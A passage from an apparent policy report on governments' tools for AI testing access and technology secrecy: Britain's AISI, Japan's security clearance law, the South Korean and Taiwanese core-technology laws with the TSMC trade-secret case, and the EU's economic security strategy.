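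It is hard to know how secure the renewed access is. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that representatives of Donald Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal. The American government had not published its new rules for frontier models. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell whether those rules prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

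### Developers that answer to another state

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI broke a written promise to Britain, since neither had committed in its memorandum to hand over models before release. A firmer promise would probably have made little difference. The White House had shown in June that it could cut off foreign users, and a company facing that threat would be unlikely to defy its own government to keep a voluntary agreement with another.

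The American and British governments also had a technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, in which they undertook to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI and to exchange staff. In 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. Such joint testing would have let American agencies examine the new models without making Britain wait, unless the agencies wanted to keep the results to themselves for a time.

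The request damaged Britain's ability to test models more than its ability to protect developers. NPSA can advise Google DeepMind on guarding its London offices, and the NCSC can warn it about hackers, without either agency seeing an unreleased model. But testing a model's safeguards requires access to the model, which the owner's home government may be able to block.

Britain has more influence over Google DeepMind than over other frontier developers, because so many of its staff and offices are in the country. But Britain's formal partner is still an American company, and the US government could restrict what Google shares with foreigners. A developer would largely avoid that risk only if it were British-owned and trained its models in Britain, and none of the frontier developers AISI depends on meets both conditions.

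### Whether AISI should have legal powers

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and only new legislation could change that. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. The same month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill would ban building superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to watch for and limit work that might lead to it, according to Jones. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

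The argument for legal powers is that AISI should not have to rely on companies' goodwill for something so important to public safety. If the law required developers to have a frontier model tested before selling it in Britain, they could no longer refuse just because testing was inconvenient, and each would know that its competitors faced the same requirement.

A law tied to sales in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it there. Parliament could instead make the law apply to any frontier developer with a British office. If the US government then told the company to withhold a model, the company could not obey both governments, and it might close its British office instead.

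Compulsion could also make testing worse. Developers now give AISI versions of their models with safeguards switched off and work with its staff on fixes. A company under a legal order might hand over only what the order required and answer questions through its lawyers. A law could try to prevent this by specifying what testers must receive, but the specification would have to be revised often as models changed.

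Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. It could help build a British industry of private testing firms and set requirements for those that check AI in critical infrastructure, while an accreditation body certifies them. It could also research ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents have done. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so AISI's influence doesn't depend entirely on seeing secret models. This work would be useful, but it could not replace the warning ministers get when a dangerous model is tested before its release.

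The government has so far chosen narrower legislation. According to Butcher, Narayan's planned changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for reporting AI-related security breaches. The changes apply to companies that run critical infrastructure and would not give AISI the right to access a model.

In late November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common safety standards. A British law alone can't solve the problem of a home government telling its companies not to cooperate, but common standards could if the United States accepted them. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves and said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in their work.

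## Japan's security clearances for companies and their staff

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024) has, since 16 May 2025, allowed Japanese ministries to share sensitive economic information with approved companies, provided the state first checks the employees who will handle it. An AI researcher could go through these checks, but the clearance would normally protect information the government had shared with the researcher's employer, not the model weights and methods the employer had developed itself.

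Japan's 2013 secrets law covers only information that other countries would label "top secret" or "secret". The 2024 Act adds a level equivalent to "confidential", according to the trade-control research centre CISTEC (March 2025). The government also wanted to bring Japan's information security into line with that of Western countries, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026).

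### How a company gets approval

Suppose a ministry learns how foreign hackers plan to attack the software that runs Japan's power grid, and wants a Tokyo AI developer to build a tool that detects them. The minister first designates the information as protected. It must concern essential public services or the supply of critical goods, which can include computer programs. It must already be secret, and a leak must be likely to harm national security. A designation lasts up to five years, and the minister can renew it until it has lasted 30 years in total, or longer with the cabinet's approval.

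The developer can't start this process itself. Japan's Cabinet Office (2025) says in its guidelines for companies that a ministry must first decide that a particular company needs the information. A start-up therefore can't apply for clearance simply to impress investors or customers.

After the ministry approaches a developer, the developer applies for approval. It must name everyone who directly holds more than 5 per cent of its voting rights, and report its directors' nationalities and how much of its revenue comes from abroad. Officials use this information to judge whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. If they still have doubts at the end of their review, they must refuse approval. This rule could be a problem for an AI start-up with foreign founders and investors.

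The developer also puts a senior manager in charge of protecting the information, trains staff at least once a year and prepares a secure room. The room needs strong walls and normally a single entrance, and the Cabinet Office recommends that it have no windows. The developer keeps paper documents in a safe and electronic ones on a computer with no internet connection that only authorised people can open. One computer is enough for reading a report on hackers, but training a large model on protected data would require a cluster cut off from the internet.

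Small companies must meet the same conditions. The Cabinet Office suggests that a ministry could give a company that does not meet them a version of the information without the sensitive details, and expects that some ministries may help pay for facilities. A company that meets the conditions signs a contract with the ministry, and checks on its staff normally follow.

### The checks on staff

The developer chooses the employees who will need the information and asks each for permission to put their name forward. Managers may not press anyone to agree or ask why someone refuses. The ministry then asks the employee for formal consent to the check, and the employee can withdraw that consent until the result arrives.

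Investigators from the Cabinet Office normally carry out the check, which covers seven subjects:

- links to spying, sabotage or terrorism against essential services and supplies
- criminal and disciplinary records
- past mishandling of information
- drug use
- mental illness
- drinking habits
- debts and other finances

Under the first subject, the employee must also give the names, dates of birth, nationalities and addresses of close relatives, a spouse's parents and children, and anyone else in the household.

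The employee fills in a questionnaire, and the employee's supervisor, who must not see the answers, fills in a separate form. Investigators interview the employee and can also question acquaintances and request records from public bodies and companies. The operating standards that Japan's cabinet adopted in January 2025 forbid them to investigate religion, political beliefs or lawful political and trade union activity.

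The minister decides whether to grant clearance, and the ministry tells both the employee and the company the result. If the minister refuses, the ministry gives its reasons only to the employee, and can withhold them if disclosing them would hinder the checks. The employee can complain in writing, but the complaint goes to the same ministry.

Clearance lasts ten years unless something raises new doubts, such as a court order to seize part of the employee's wages to pay a debt. If a second ministry wants to share information with the same person, it makes its own decision but can usually rely on the first investigation.

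Anyone who deliberately leaks the information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to ¥5 million, or both. This still applies after they leave the job. A careless leak can bring up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000. The five-year maximum also applies to outsiders who obtain the information by fraud, theft or hacking in order to help a foreign country, make an illicit gain or cause serious harm. A court can fine a company too if its staff commit the deliberate offences in the course of its business.

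### Whether consent is free

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations criticised the plan before it became law, mainly because it would intrude into private life and put pressure on employees to consent. Rengo (2025), Japan's main trade union confederation, accepted the law's purpose but had similar concerns. It asked for a system that would prevent violations of employees' rights and unfair treatment at work.

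Japan's Cabinet Office replied in July 2024 that ministries would check only people who needed the information, ask only about the seven subjects and keep the answers from employers. It argued that refusing someone clearance is a judgement only about the risk of a leak, not about their character or ability. The operating standards forbid employers to use the result in appraisals, dismissals, disciplinary action or unfavourable transfers. The Act bars a company from using a result, or the fact that someone refused consent, for anything except protecting the designated information.

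These rules answer part of the objection. But the ministry tells the company when an employee refuses consent, and a person without clearance can't work on the protected part of the project. The company has to give that work to someone else, and an employee whose promotion depended on the project may lose a good deal without the employer breaking any rule. It would also be hard to prove that a later poor appraisal resulted from the refusal. *重要経済安保情報保護活用法のガイドライン及びQ&Aの公表* (上田, 松本 and colleagues, 2025), a special issue of their law firm's newsletter published nearly five months after the Cabinet Office's guidance, discusses employment questions, including which personnel decisions the ban covers.

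The Act includes no criminal penalty for an employer that misuses the result of an employee's security check. The check collects information about relatives, but the Act requires only the employee's consent.

In September 2025, staff at Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority misread the standards and sent the Cabinet Office a list that included the name and date of birth of a person who had refused consent to vetting. Officials then reminded every government body of the rules. The Cabinet Office's independent inspector of public records (2026) checks whether ministries designate and store information properly, but not how they vet people. Committees in both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and a panel of outside experts oversee the vetting.

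### Whose secrets the law protects

Koarai (2024), a prosecutor who worked on the government team that prepared the legislation, describes it as a law to protect important security information that the state holds. For an AI developer, the law's protection depends on where the information came from.

| Information | Does the clearance law protect it? |
|---|---|
| A government report on hackers, shared with the developer | Yes |
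| Results of research for a ministry, which the developer agreed to keep secret | Yes, if the ministry designates them |
| An account of the developer's weak points, which it gave to a ministry | Only in the government's hands |
| Weights and methods from the developer's own work | No |

In the third case, a designation does little to protect a company's own secrets. A developer might warn a ministry about a flaw in its servers, and the minister might designate that warning. Under the operating standards, the designation alone does not bind the developer. Its staff can still handle the same information without clearance, and the law's penalties do not apply if they leak it. A summary that officials compile from several companies' reports is also separate from the original reports, according to a Cabinet Office note of November 2024.

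Research for a ministry is an exception. A ministry can ask a developer to carry out a project and designate the expected results before they exist. If such a project produces a new way to find malicious code in power-grid software, the developer holds a protected secret that it created itself. Only cleared staff can work with the method, and a hacker who steals it for a foreign state can go to prison under the Act.

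A developer protected this way must hand the method to the ministry on request and may not pass it to customers, so it could lose a profitable product. The developer must also consent and sign a contract, and the information must meet the same tests as for any other designation. The arrangement cannot protect a model the developer has already built for its own business.

Research like this may depend on one person who can't be replaced. The Cabinet Office therefore allows ministries to complete the checks before signing the contract, so that the company does not commit to a project it can't carry out.

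### What clearance would give an AI developer

A developer would benefit most immediately from specific information about threats. In a confidential briefing, officials could tell a company which of its systems a foreign service had studied, rather than giving the general warning about hackers that all companies might get from a public advisory. The developer could also join government research that uses protected information.

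Foreign contracts are a less certain benefit. KDDI Research (2026), part of a Japanese telecommunications group, sees the law as a way for private companies to take part in international security arrangements. Japan can share designated information with governments that protect it to an equivalent standard, and its operating standards cover foreign information from joint research. But each foreign government decides whom to trust with its secrets. A developer also can't get clearance just to bid for a foreign contract unless a Japanese ministry has information to share with it.

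Japan, like Britain, vets only people who are expected to handle the state's own protected information. A developer therefore can't have researchers vetted for access to its model weights, even if they volunteer, so clearance doesn't help it decide whom to trust with them.

The privacy rules also stop a developer from using the result of a check made for another purpose. If a ministry refuses to clear a researcher because of large debts, for example, the researcher's employer may not use that refusal as a reason to cut off the researcher's access to the weights. The rule protects the researcher from losing other work, but it also means the company cannot use the state's vetting to protect its most valuable secrets.

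Cleared staff can still leave for a foreign rival. They must keep the government's information secret while it remains protected, but the Act does not cover what they remember about their employer's training methods.

### Who has clearance so far

No company, and therefore no AI developer, had approval by the end of 2025, and no company employee had been through the checks, according to the Japanese government's first annual report to the Diet (June 2026). Two government bodies had completed checks on 18 officials, 17 of them at the Cabinet Office, and Jiji Press reported that all of them passed. Three other officials had refused to consent to the checks.

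These figures cover only the law's first seven and a half months. Many more officials have probably received clearance since then, because ministries had already requested 217 investigations, all of government staff. Ministries also had less need to hurry at first, because a temporary rule let them choose officials to handle the information without clearance until 14 May 2026.

No later count seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Some companies may have gained approval without announcing it. The Cabinet Office lets companies disclose their approval but warns that doing so could attract people who want the information.

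Another possible reason for the slow start is that much of the designated information is useful mainly to officials or to companies that run infrastructure. Nine government bodies made 20 designations in 2025, covering subjects such as encryption for Japan's navigation satellites, police tactics for defending infrastructure and quantum technology information from a foreign government. Some of this might interest an AI developer.

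The outside experts who reviewed the report noticed that companies had made little use of the law. One comment was that the government should find out whether companies know about the system, want the information and can afford the security measures, and whether ministries have anything they want to share. Another was that companies would face extra work if each ministry set a different standard. The Cabinet Office's guidelines allow such differences.

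### Trade secrets and sensitive patents

A developer's own secrets are protected mainly by the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, Japan's trade secret law. It covers information that is useful to a business, not publicly known and managed as a secret by the company. Closed weights can qualify but published ones can't, as under Britain's National Security Act. Because the company must manage the information as a secret, ordinary security matters more than it does under the British Act, which can protect a secret that the company failed to guard. A Japanese developer that let all its staff copy an unmarked file might struggle to show that the file was a trade secret.

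A company can ask a civil court to stop someone using a stolen secret and to award damages. Criminal penalties reach ten years in prison and a fine of ¥20 million, or ¥30 million in certain cases involving use abroad. The maximum prison sentence is twice that for leaking information under the clearance law. Prosecutors must show that the thief wanted to make an improper gain or harm the owner, but they need not prove a link to a foreign state, so the law can apply to a researcher who copies files for a private rival.

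The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the inventor files it. Since 1 May 2024, however, Chapter V of the Government of Japan's *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security* (2022), usually called the Economic Security Promotion Act, has let the state keep some applications secret. The patent office picks out applications in listed sensitive fields, and the Cabinet Office then examines the security risk. If the Cabinet Office orders secrecy, the patent office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while the order lasts. The inventor may not disclose the invention and needs permission to use it, but can claim compensation for losses.

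Patent secrecy gives most AI developers little protection, because they would not normally patent model weights and can keep a training method secret by not applying for a patent. The scheme matters more to a developer that invents something with military uses and hopes to sell it, because a secrecy order could block the sale. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the scheme works, since the Cabinet Office has designated some of its analysis of the scheme under the clearance law.

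The clearance law does not appear to have changed in 2026, apart from the end of the temporary rule for officials. A bill did propose amending the Economic Security Promotion Act, and *What Is Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act?* (Hamamoto, 2026), written in July, describes the Act as though the amendment had passed. The consultancy Edelman Global Advisory expected the amendment to add support for overseas projects, wider coverage of health care and of services behind critical goods, and more policy analysis. None of these would directly protect a developer's weights or methods.

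Japan also requires companies to report to the government before signing certain contracts that would transfer listed technologies abroad, but the examples in CISTEC (2025) are manufacturing techniques for components, materials and equipment, not AI.

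## Core technology laws in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan use criminal law to protect secrets that companies have developed themselves, most of which Japan's clearance law does not cover. Each has a core technology law that sets heavier penalties for stealing technologies on an official list. In South Korea, a company that owns a listed technology may also need the government's permission to export it or to sell itself to a foreign buyer.

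Both laws responded to the loss of industrial secrets, especially in chips. By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have listed AI models as a core technology, though Taiwan was about to add some of the hardware that runs them.

### How a technology gets onto the Korean list

South Korea's main law dates from 2006. It aims to stop vital technologies from reaching foreign countries or companies without the government's knowledge, according to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023). The government therefore wants to hear about each transfer in time to object, but doesn't try to prevent them all.

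The industry minister decides what goes on the list after discussion by a committee that the minister chairs. A "national core technology" must have high economic value or growth potential, and leaking it abroad must risk serious harm to national security or the economy. The minister must consider the market share of products that use a technology and the state of research in the field, and must keep the list as short as possible. The list includes technologies from industries such as semiconductors, displays, ships and cars.

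A company that isn't sure whether an entry covers its technology, such as a new way to make memory chips, can ask the ministry for a ruling. Companies could once avoid a ruling by not asking, but amendments that the National Assembly passed on 27 December 2024 let the authorities require a company to go through the process. A company found to hold a core technology must then register, as Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* explains. Registration gives the state a record of which companies hold which core technologies.

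The holder must control access to the places where it keeps the technology and take other protective measures. It must also tell the ministry and investigators if the technology leaks or seems likely to, a duty that British developers do not have.

The rules on exports depend on who paid for the research. If the state helped to fund it, the company needs approval before it transfers the technology to a foreign company. If the company paid for all of it, it only has to notify the ministry first, but the minister can stop or reverse a transfer that would seriously harm national security. Foreign takeovers require approval or notice on the same basis.

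In South Korea, a person who leaks a core technology for use abroad faces at least three years in prison. The maximum fine was due to rise from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (roughly $4.8 million) on 22 July 2025, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025). Under the amendments, prosecutors also no longer have to prove that the accused intended the technology for use abroad, only that the accused knew it would be used there, according to *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025). Courts can now award a victim up to five times its losses, up from three.

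### Designated experts

A second Korean law, passed in 2022, combines support for strategic industries with tighter control of their technology. It has its own list of technologies, which initially covered chips, displays and batteries. A company needs approval to export anything on this list, regardless of who paid for the research, and leaking it abroad is punishable by at least five years in prison.

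This law also lets a company designate the experts who handle a listed technology. The company can offer an expert a contract that bars them from joining foreign competitors for a set period, protects secrets and requires them to report any new job after leaving. If the company fears a leak, it can ask the government for the expert's entry and exit records, provided the expert consents.

These limits come from a contract, so an expert can refuse to sign, though refusing may be difficult for someone who wants to be promoted. Courts may also decline to enforce the contract. South Korea's constitution protects the freedom to choose an occupation, and courts reviewing a ban on joining a competitor consider how long it lasts and what the employee got in return.

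Companies want more help than the law gives them. In October 2026 the government said it would look for ways to keep key staff in advanced industries while interfering as little as possible with constitutional rights. *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대* (주, 2026) reported that the ideas included incentives to stay and information that would let a company check whether a former employee had changed jobs. Companies had asked for such measures at meetings with officials, which suggests that existing contracts do not reliably show them where their former experts have gone.

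### Korean cases and sentences

South Korean police have sent more cases of technology leaking abroad to prosecutors each year, from 9 in 2021 to 12 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. Of the 27, 20 involved China. The industry ministry cited a rise in the number of people caught when it argued for heavier penalties, according to The Korea Times (2024). But police set up a new national investigation office in 2021, so part of the rise may reflect harder searching rather than more theft.

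South Korean courts were lenient, at least until recently. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby that wanted tougher sentences, counted 33 first-instance judgments under the industrial technology law in 2021. Of these, 20 were acquittals, nine were suspended prison sentences, two were fines and two were prison terms.

The many acquittals are a bigger problem for the law than short sentences, because raising the maximum sentence has no effect when prosecutors lose. Requiring proof of knowledge rather than intention may help. The government also plans to let courts ask the industry ministry whether stolen material counts as protected industrial technology, which suggests that some defendants have avoided conviction by disputing this.

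South Korea's sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range to judges, became stricter in 2024. The standard range for taking a trade secret within the country became 10 months to 3 years, up from 8 months to 2 years, according to Managing IP's *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea*. For leaks abroad, the highest recommended sentence rose from 9 years to 15, according to Data Center Dynamics' *South Korea trebles maximum prison sentence for tech IP theft*. Judges can still suspend a sentence of three years or less, so an offender who receives the three-year minimum for core technologies may still avoid prison.

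It is too early to tell whether the 2025 penalties deter anyone. They apply only to leaks after July 2025, and an investigation and trial can easily take more than a year. Even so, the government's October 2026 plan would let it confiscate more of a thief's gains and would set minimum damages at what the victim spent developing the technology. It would also give ministry officials police powers to investigate leaks. Ministers intended to introduce bills amending both laws that month.

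### Taiwan's offence of economic espionage

On 20 May 2022, Taiwan's parliament added new trade secret offences to the National Security Act rather than to the ordinary trade secrets law. Chinese competitors had stolen trade secrets from several Taiwanese technology companies, according to the lawyers Mao, Yu and Chiang (2025) in *Venture Capital 2025*. A year before the amendment, the economy ministry had been reluctant to toughen the ordinary law, arguing that parliament had already strengthened it and that officials should judge breaches case by case (Taipei Times, 2021).

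The amendments created two offences. A person commits economic espionage by stealing, copying or otherwise improperly obtaining a core technology secret for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, a hostile foreign force or a body that one of them controls. Using or disclosing such a secret for any of them is also economic espionage. The second offence covers taking a core technology secret to use it outside Taiwan, even if no foreign government is involved.

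| Offence | What prosecutors must show | Prison | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: leaking a core technology | The accused knew of the use abroad | At least 3 years | 6.5 billion won |
| Taiwan: economic espionage | The accused acted for a foreign state or a body it controls | 5 to 12 years | NT$100 million |
| Taiwan: overseas use | The accused meant to use the secret outside Taiwan | 3 to 10 years | NT$50 million |

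The figures for economic espionage come from TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). The figures for overseas use come from Organiser's *Taiwan legislators seek to pass bills to protect 'core' tech* (2022), published while the bill was still before parliament. NT$100 million is a little over $3 million.

Neither offence could apply until the government published a list of protected technologies. The National Science and Technology Council, the government's science agency, issued a list of 22 in December 2023, and the offences then took effect, according to Chung's *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*. A technology can be listed only if its loss to foreigners would significantly damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development, and it must also meet further conditions, such as a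 link to defence needs.

A listed technology gets this protection only while it remains a trade secret. Jones Day's *Taiwan's Enhanced Trade Secret Restrictions and Stricter Penalties* (2023) gives conditions much like Japan's, including that the owner take reasonable steps to protect the secret. Unlike the Korean law, these offences do not stop the owner from selling or publishing its own technology, although other Taiwanese rules on exports and investment may.

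Parliament also restricted travel to mainland China by people who work on core technologies with government funding above a set level. They must get approval from a government committee before they go, and an unapproved trip can bring a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million. The restriction continues for three years after they leave or the funding ends. Taipei Times (2022) described the measure more broadly, as a ban on unapproved trips by employees in key industries, but an engineer at a company that pays for its own research can travel freely, however valuable their knowledge. China requires approval for some AI staff to go abroad, even when no state money paid for their work.

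Requiring approval for a trip lets officials ask about it beforehand but can't prevent a meeting in Tokyo or a video call with a recruiter in Shanghai.

### The theft of TSMC's two-nanometre secrets

The first judgment under Taiwan's new offences concerned the Taiwan subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with machines for etching tiny patterns into silicon. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had joined the subsidiary's marketing division, wanted the subsidiary to win more of TSMC's business for its most advanced chips, the two-nanometre generation.

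In August 2023 Chen met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file containing secrets about two-nanometre chips on a work laptop, according to a court summary in Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft*. Prosecutors said that until 2025 Chen repeatedly asked Wu and another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, for secrets and photographed the information so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and qualify them for mass production.

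Prosecutors charged the three on 27 August 2025. They later charged Tokyo Electron's unit with failing to supervise Chen. After finding more TSMC secrets on one of its hard drives, they charged another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, and a Tokyo Electron employee, Lu Yi-yin. The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court ruled on 27 April 2026.

| Defendant | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | 10 years in prison |
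| Chen Wei-chieh | 6 years in prison |
| Wu Ping-chun | 3 years in prison |
| Ko Yi-ping | 2 years in prison |
| Lu Yi-yin, who deleted evidence | 10 months, suspended |
| Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit | NT$150 million fine, suspended if it paid TSMC NT$100 million and the state NT$50 million |

Prosecutors had sought a 14-year sentence for Chen Li-ming, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Cracks Down on TSMC Tech Leak*. The court found that Chen had acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. The Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July 2026, making their sentences final. Lu's appeal was still pending that day, according to 謝's (2026) *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*.

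The case took 11 months from the first charges to a final ruling, and produced both a conviction and a payment to the victim. Unlike British prosecutors using the National Security Act's trade secrets offence, Taiwanese prosecutors didn't have to prove a link to a foreign power.

A list's timing also matters. The court convicted Chen and Wu partly under the ordinary trade secrets law, probably because their offences began in August 2023, four months before the government published its first list.

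A harder test of Taiwan's law began on 20 July 2026, when prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. The case grew out of an investigation into a suspected spy network linked to China's military (James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, counted four former employees among the accused. No court had ruled on the allegations when these reports were published. Even if all four go to prison, Taiwan will not be able to punish anyone in China who ordered the alleged theft.

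### Which AI technologies are on the lists

Taiwan's list had grown to 42 technologies by November 2026, when the science council proposed a draft that would add four entries and change six, in fields including chips, AI, space, defence, drones and biotechnology. SETN (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reported that the council expected to publish the final version by the end of the year.

The AI entry in the headlines is hardware. 台灣大紀元's *國科會擴大核心技術列管至46項 高階AI載板、無人機飛控入列* names high-end AI substrates, the layered boards that connect an AI chip to the rest of a computer, and drone flight control. Flight control includes software, but it is very different from a language model. The existing entry for chips of 14 nanometres or less covers TSMC's methods for making AI processors. Model weights and general training methods do not appear to be on the list or in the draft.

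Similarly, South Korea's core technology list protects the making of advanced memory chips, which AI computers need in large numbers, but does not appear to include large language models. In October 2026, the government promised to list technologies promptly when they need protection, but it did not name AI as one of them.

Korean and Taiwanese AI developers still have some legal protection, because closed weights and unpublished methods can be trade secrets. Ordinary Korean trade secrets law allows up to 15 years in prison for leaking them abroad, and Taiwan's equivalent allows up to 10. Listing the developers' technology under the core technology laws would raise the minimum sentence in both places. In South Korea, it would also bring registration, reporting duties and control of exports and takeovers, so the biggest effect would be on what developers themselves could do.

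### Why AI is hard to list

Chip technology suits a list because the whole industry measures progress the same way, so an entry for "14 nanometres or less" also covers later generations.

AI has no equally stable measure. A government could list models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but better methods reduce the amount needed for a given result. If that amount halves every eight months, as in the estimate RAND cited, a developer could match a listed model after two years with an eighth of the computing power, and the new model would fall below the limit. Taiwan took about 18 months to produce its first list after the 2022 amendments. At the same rate of progress, the computing power needed would have fallen to about a fifth in that time.

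A broader entry, such as "methods for training advanced language models", would stay current but leave researchers unsure what they could legally share. This uncertainty is a serious fault because breaking the law can mean years in prison. South Korea's system of rulings would partly solve the problem, since a developer could ask whether a particular method is covered. But a developer that changes its methods every few weeks would have to ask constantly and explain each secret to officials.

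AI researchers publish a great deal, and once a paper is online, the method in it is no longer a trade secret. Taiwan's offences would not apply to someone who used that method, even if the technology were listed. Listing could therefore protect only what a developer had kept secret, such as details of its training data or failed experiments.

Weights pose another difficulty because a thief can benefit fully from them right away. The photographs from TSMC were useful to a company that already made etching machines, and even that company needed time to improve its machines with them. Someone who copies a model's weights in a few hours can run the model the same day on rented computers, so punishment comes too late to limit the damage. The threat of punishment might deter an employee with a family and a house in Seoul, but it would probably not deter a hacker working for a foreign intelligence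 service.

Training methods resemble chip secrets more closely. An engineer could photograph a description of one from a colleague's screen, as Chen did, without triggering any limit on network traffic. The long prison sentences in the TSMC case would be most relevant to AI developers for protecting these methods, since insiders are the people most able to take them and the police can usually find those insiders.

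Open release is the most awkward problem for South Korea. LG and Upstage have both published model weights that anyone can download, including foreign companies. If their technology were on the list, a release might count as a transfer abroad and need approval or notice. If it did not count, a developer could publish technology that it was not allowed to sell to a Japanese customer. China's export controls on AI raise the same question. Taiwan mostly avoids it because its offences apply to people who take secrets without permission, not to owners who publish their own weights.

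Korean officials could settle the matter by exempting open releases or by reviewing each major model once before publication. An exemption would be simple, but it would give the state no control over a release it considered dangerous. A review could delay a model's release, which matters because a developer's lead can be only a few months.

Ordinary sales would raise similar questions. A foreign customer that uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, which probably wouldn't count as a transfer of technology. A foreign bank that wants to run the model on its own servers would need the weights, so the developer would have to wait for the ministry's decision while its American rivals might already be negotiating.

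### Whether to extend the lists to AI

Listing AI as a core technology would let South Korea block the sale of a promising developer to a foreign buyer, which is a stronger reason to list it than fear of theft. The October 2026 plan would extend takeover reviews to foreigners who buy through a Korean company or organisation, and to companies that sell or close their overseas subsidiaries. If Manus had been a Korean company with a listed technology, its home government could have objected before the sale to Meta rather than months afterwards.

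That power would harm start-ups even if officials never used it. Foreign investors in a start-up usually hope to sell their shares, often to a larger company. If the most likely buyers are American and a ministry can refuse them, investors will offer less money up front. A developer that expected this could register abroad before anyone ruled that its technology was on the list.

Companies would also face more overlapping rules. South Korea has amended its espionage law as well, and Hwawoo, a Korean law firm, advises companies to classify their information in advance because four laws may now apply to it. Samsung can employ people to do that, but a start-up with 30 researchers would have to take some of them away from their work.

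A 2022 commentary in the Taipei Times accepted that Taiwan's amendments were necessary for national security but warned that they might restrict people and companies in science and technology. For AI researchers, the travel rule would probably be the main restriction. Once its subject was on the list, a university team with enough government funding would need approval to attend a conference in Beijing, both while it was funded and for three years afterward. Some researchers would prefer to change subject or work in another country.

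South Korea and Taiwan have less to protect in AI models than in chips. Ha Jung-woo, South Korea's AI policy chief, said in August 2026 that the government should review whether its national project to build large models could narrow the gap with the frontier (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha was more worried about losing access to foreign models than about foreigners stealing Korean ones, since the United States had restricted an Anthropic model in June. Anyone trying to steal the most capable AI would have better targets in other countries, and strong Chinese models are available to download. But foreign rivals could learn a great deal about making chips from TSMC and Samsung.

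For now, both governments have good reason to leave language models off their lists. If a Korean or Taiwanese developer takes the lead, a narrow entry for unpublished training methods and closed weights would protect what matters most. Taiwan could add one with little harm to the developer, as long as it kept the travel rule from reaching too many academics. South Korea would first have to separate the penalties for theft from the controls on owners, because its present law protects a developer with those penalties only if the developer is also subject to the controls.

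## The European Union's economic security strategy and its assessment of AI

Each of the European Union's 27 member states is responsible for its own security, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses shared risks, recommends action and proposes rules for the common market. The EU has no criminal law like South Korea's or Taiwan's against stealing core technologies. In 2023 the Commission asked member states to assess the risks to European AI with it. The strongest binding measure since then is a regulation on foreign takeovers, and member states have until about the start of 2028 to comply with it.

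### Promoting, protecting and partnering

On 20 June 2023 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published an economic security strategy. It aimed to reduce the risks of trade and investment while keeping Europe's economy as open as possible, according to the Commission's *An EU approach to enhance economic security* (2023).

The strategy divides the EU's work into promoting, protecting and partnering. A factsheet from the European Commission (2023) describes promoting as strengthening the common market, innovation and industry. Protecting means using existing and new tools against security risks, and partnering means working with reliable countries, partly through trade agreements. The EU-backed fund's investment in Mistral is an example of promoting, and a review of a foreign buyer would be one of protecting. The two can overlap, since a start-up that can raise enough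 money in Europe has less reason to sell to an American or Chinese company.

Agence Europe's *European Commission lays foundations for discussions on strengthening EU’s economic security* reported that the protective proposals were the most sensitive because they involved more control over European investments and exports. Companies lose business under such controls, and national governments were used to deciding on them themselves.

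The strategy sorted the risks into four groups: weak supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, leaks of technology, and economic pressure from other countries. The theft of an AI developer's weights or methods counts as a technology leak.

### How the EU assessed AI

In October 2023 the Commission listed ten critical technologies and recommended that member states urgently assess four of them with it: AI, advanced semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) used three criteria to choose the four:

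- whether the technology could transform whole sectors or make them much more efficient
- whether both civilians and armed forces could use it
- whether someone could misuse it to violate human rights

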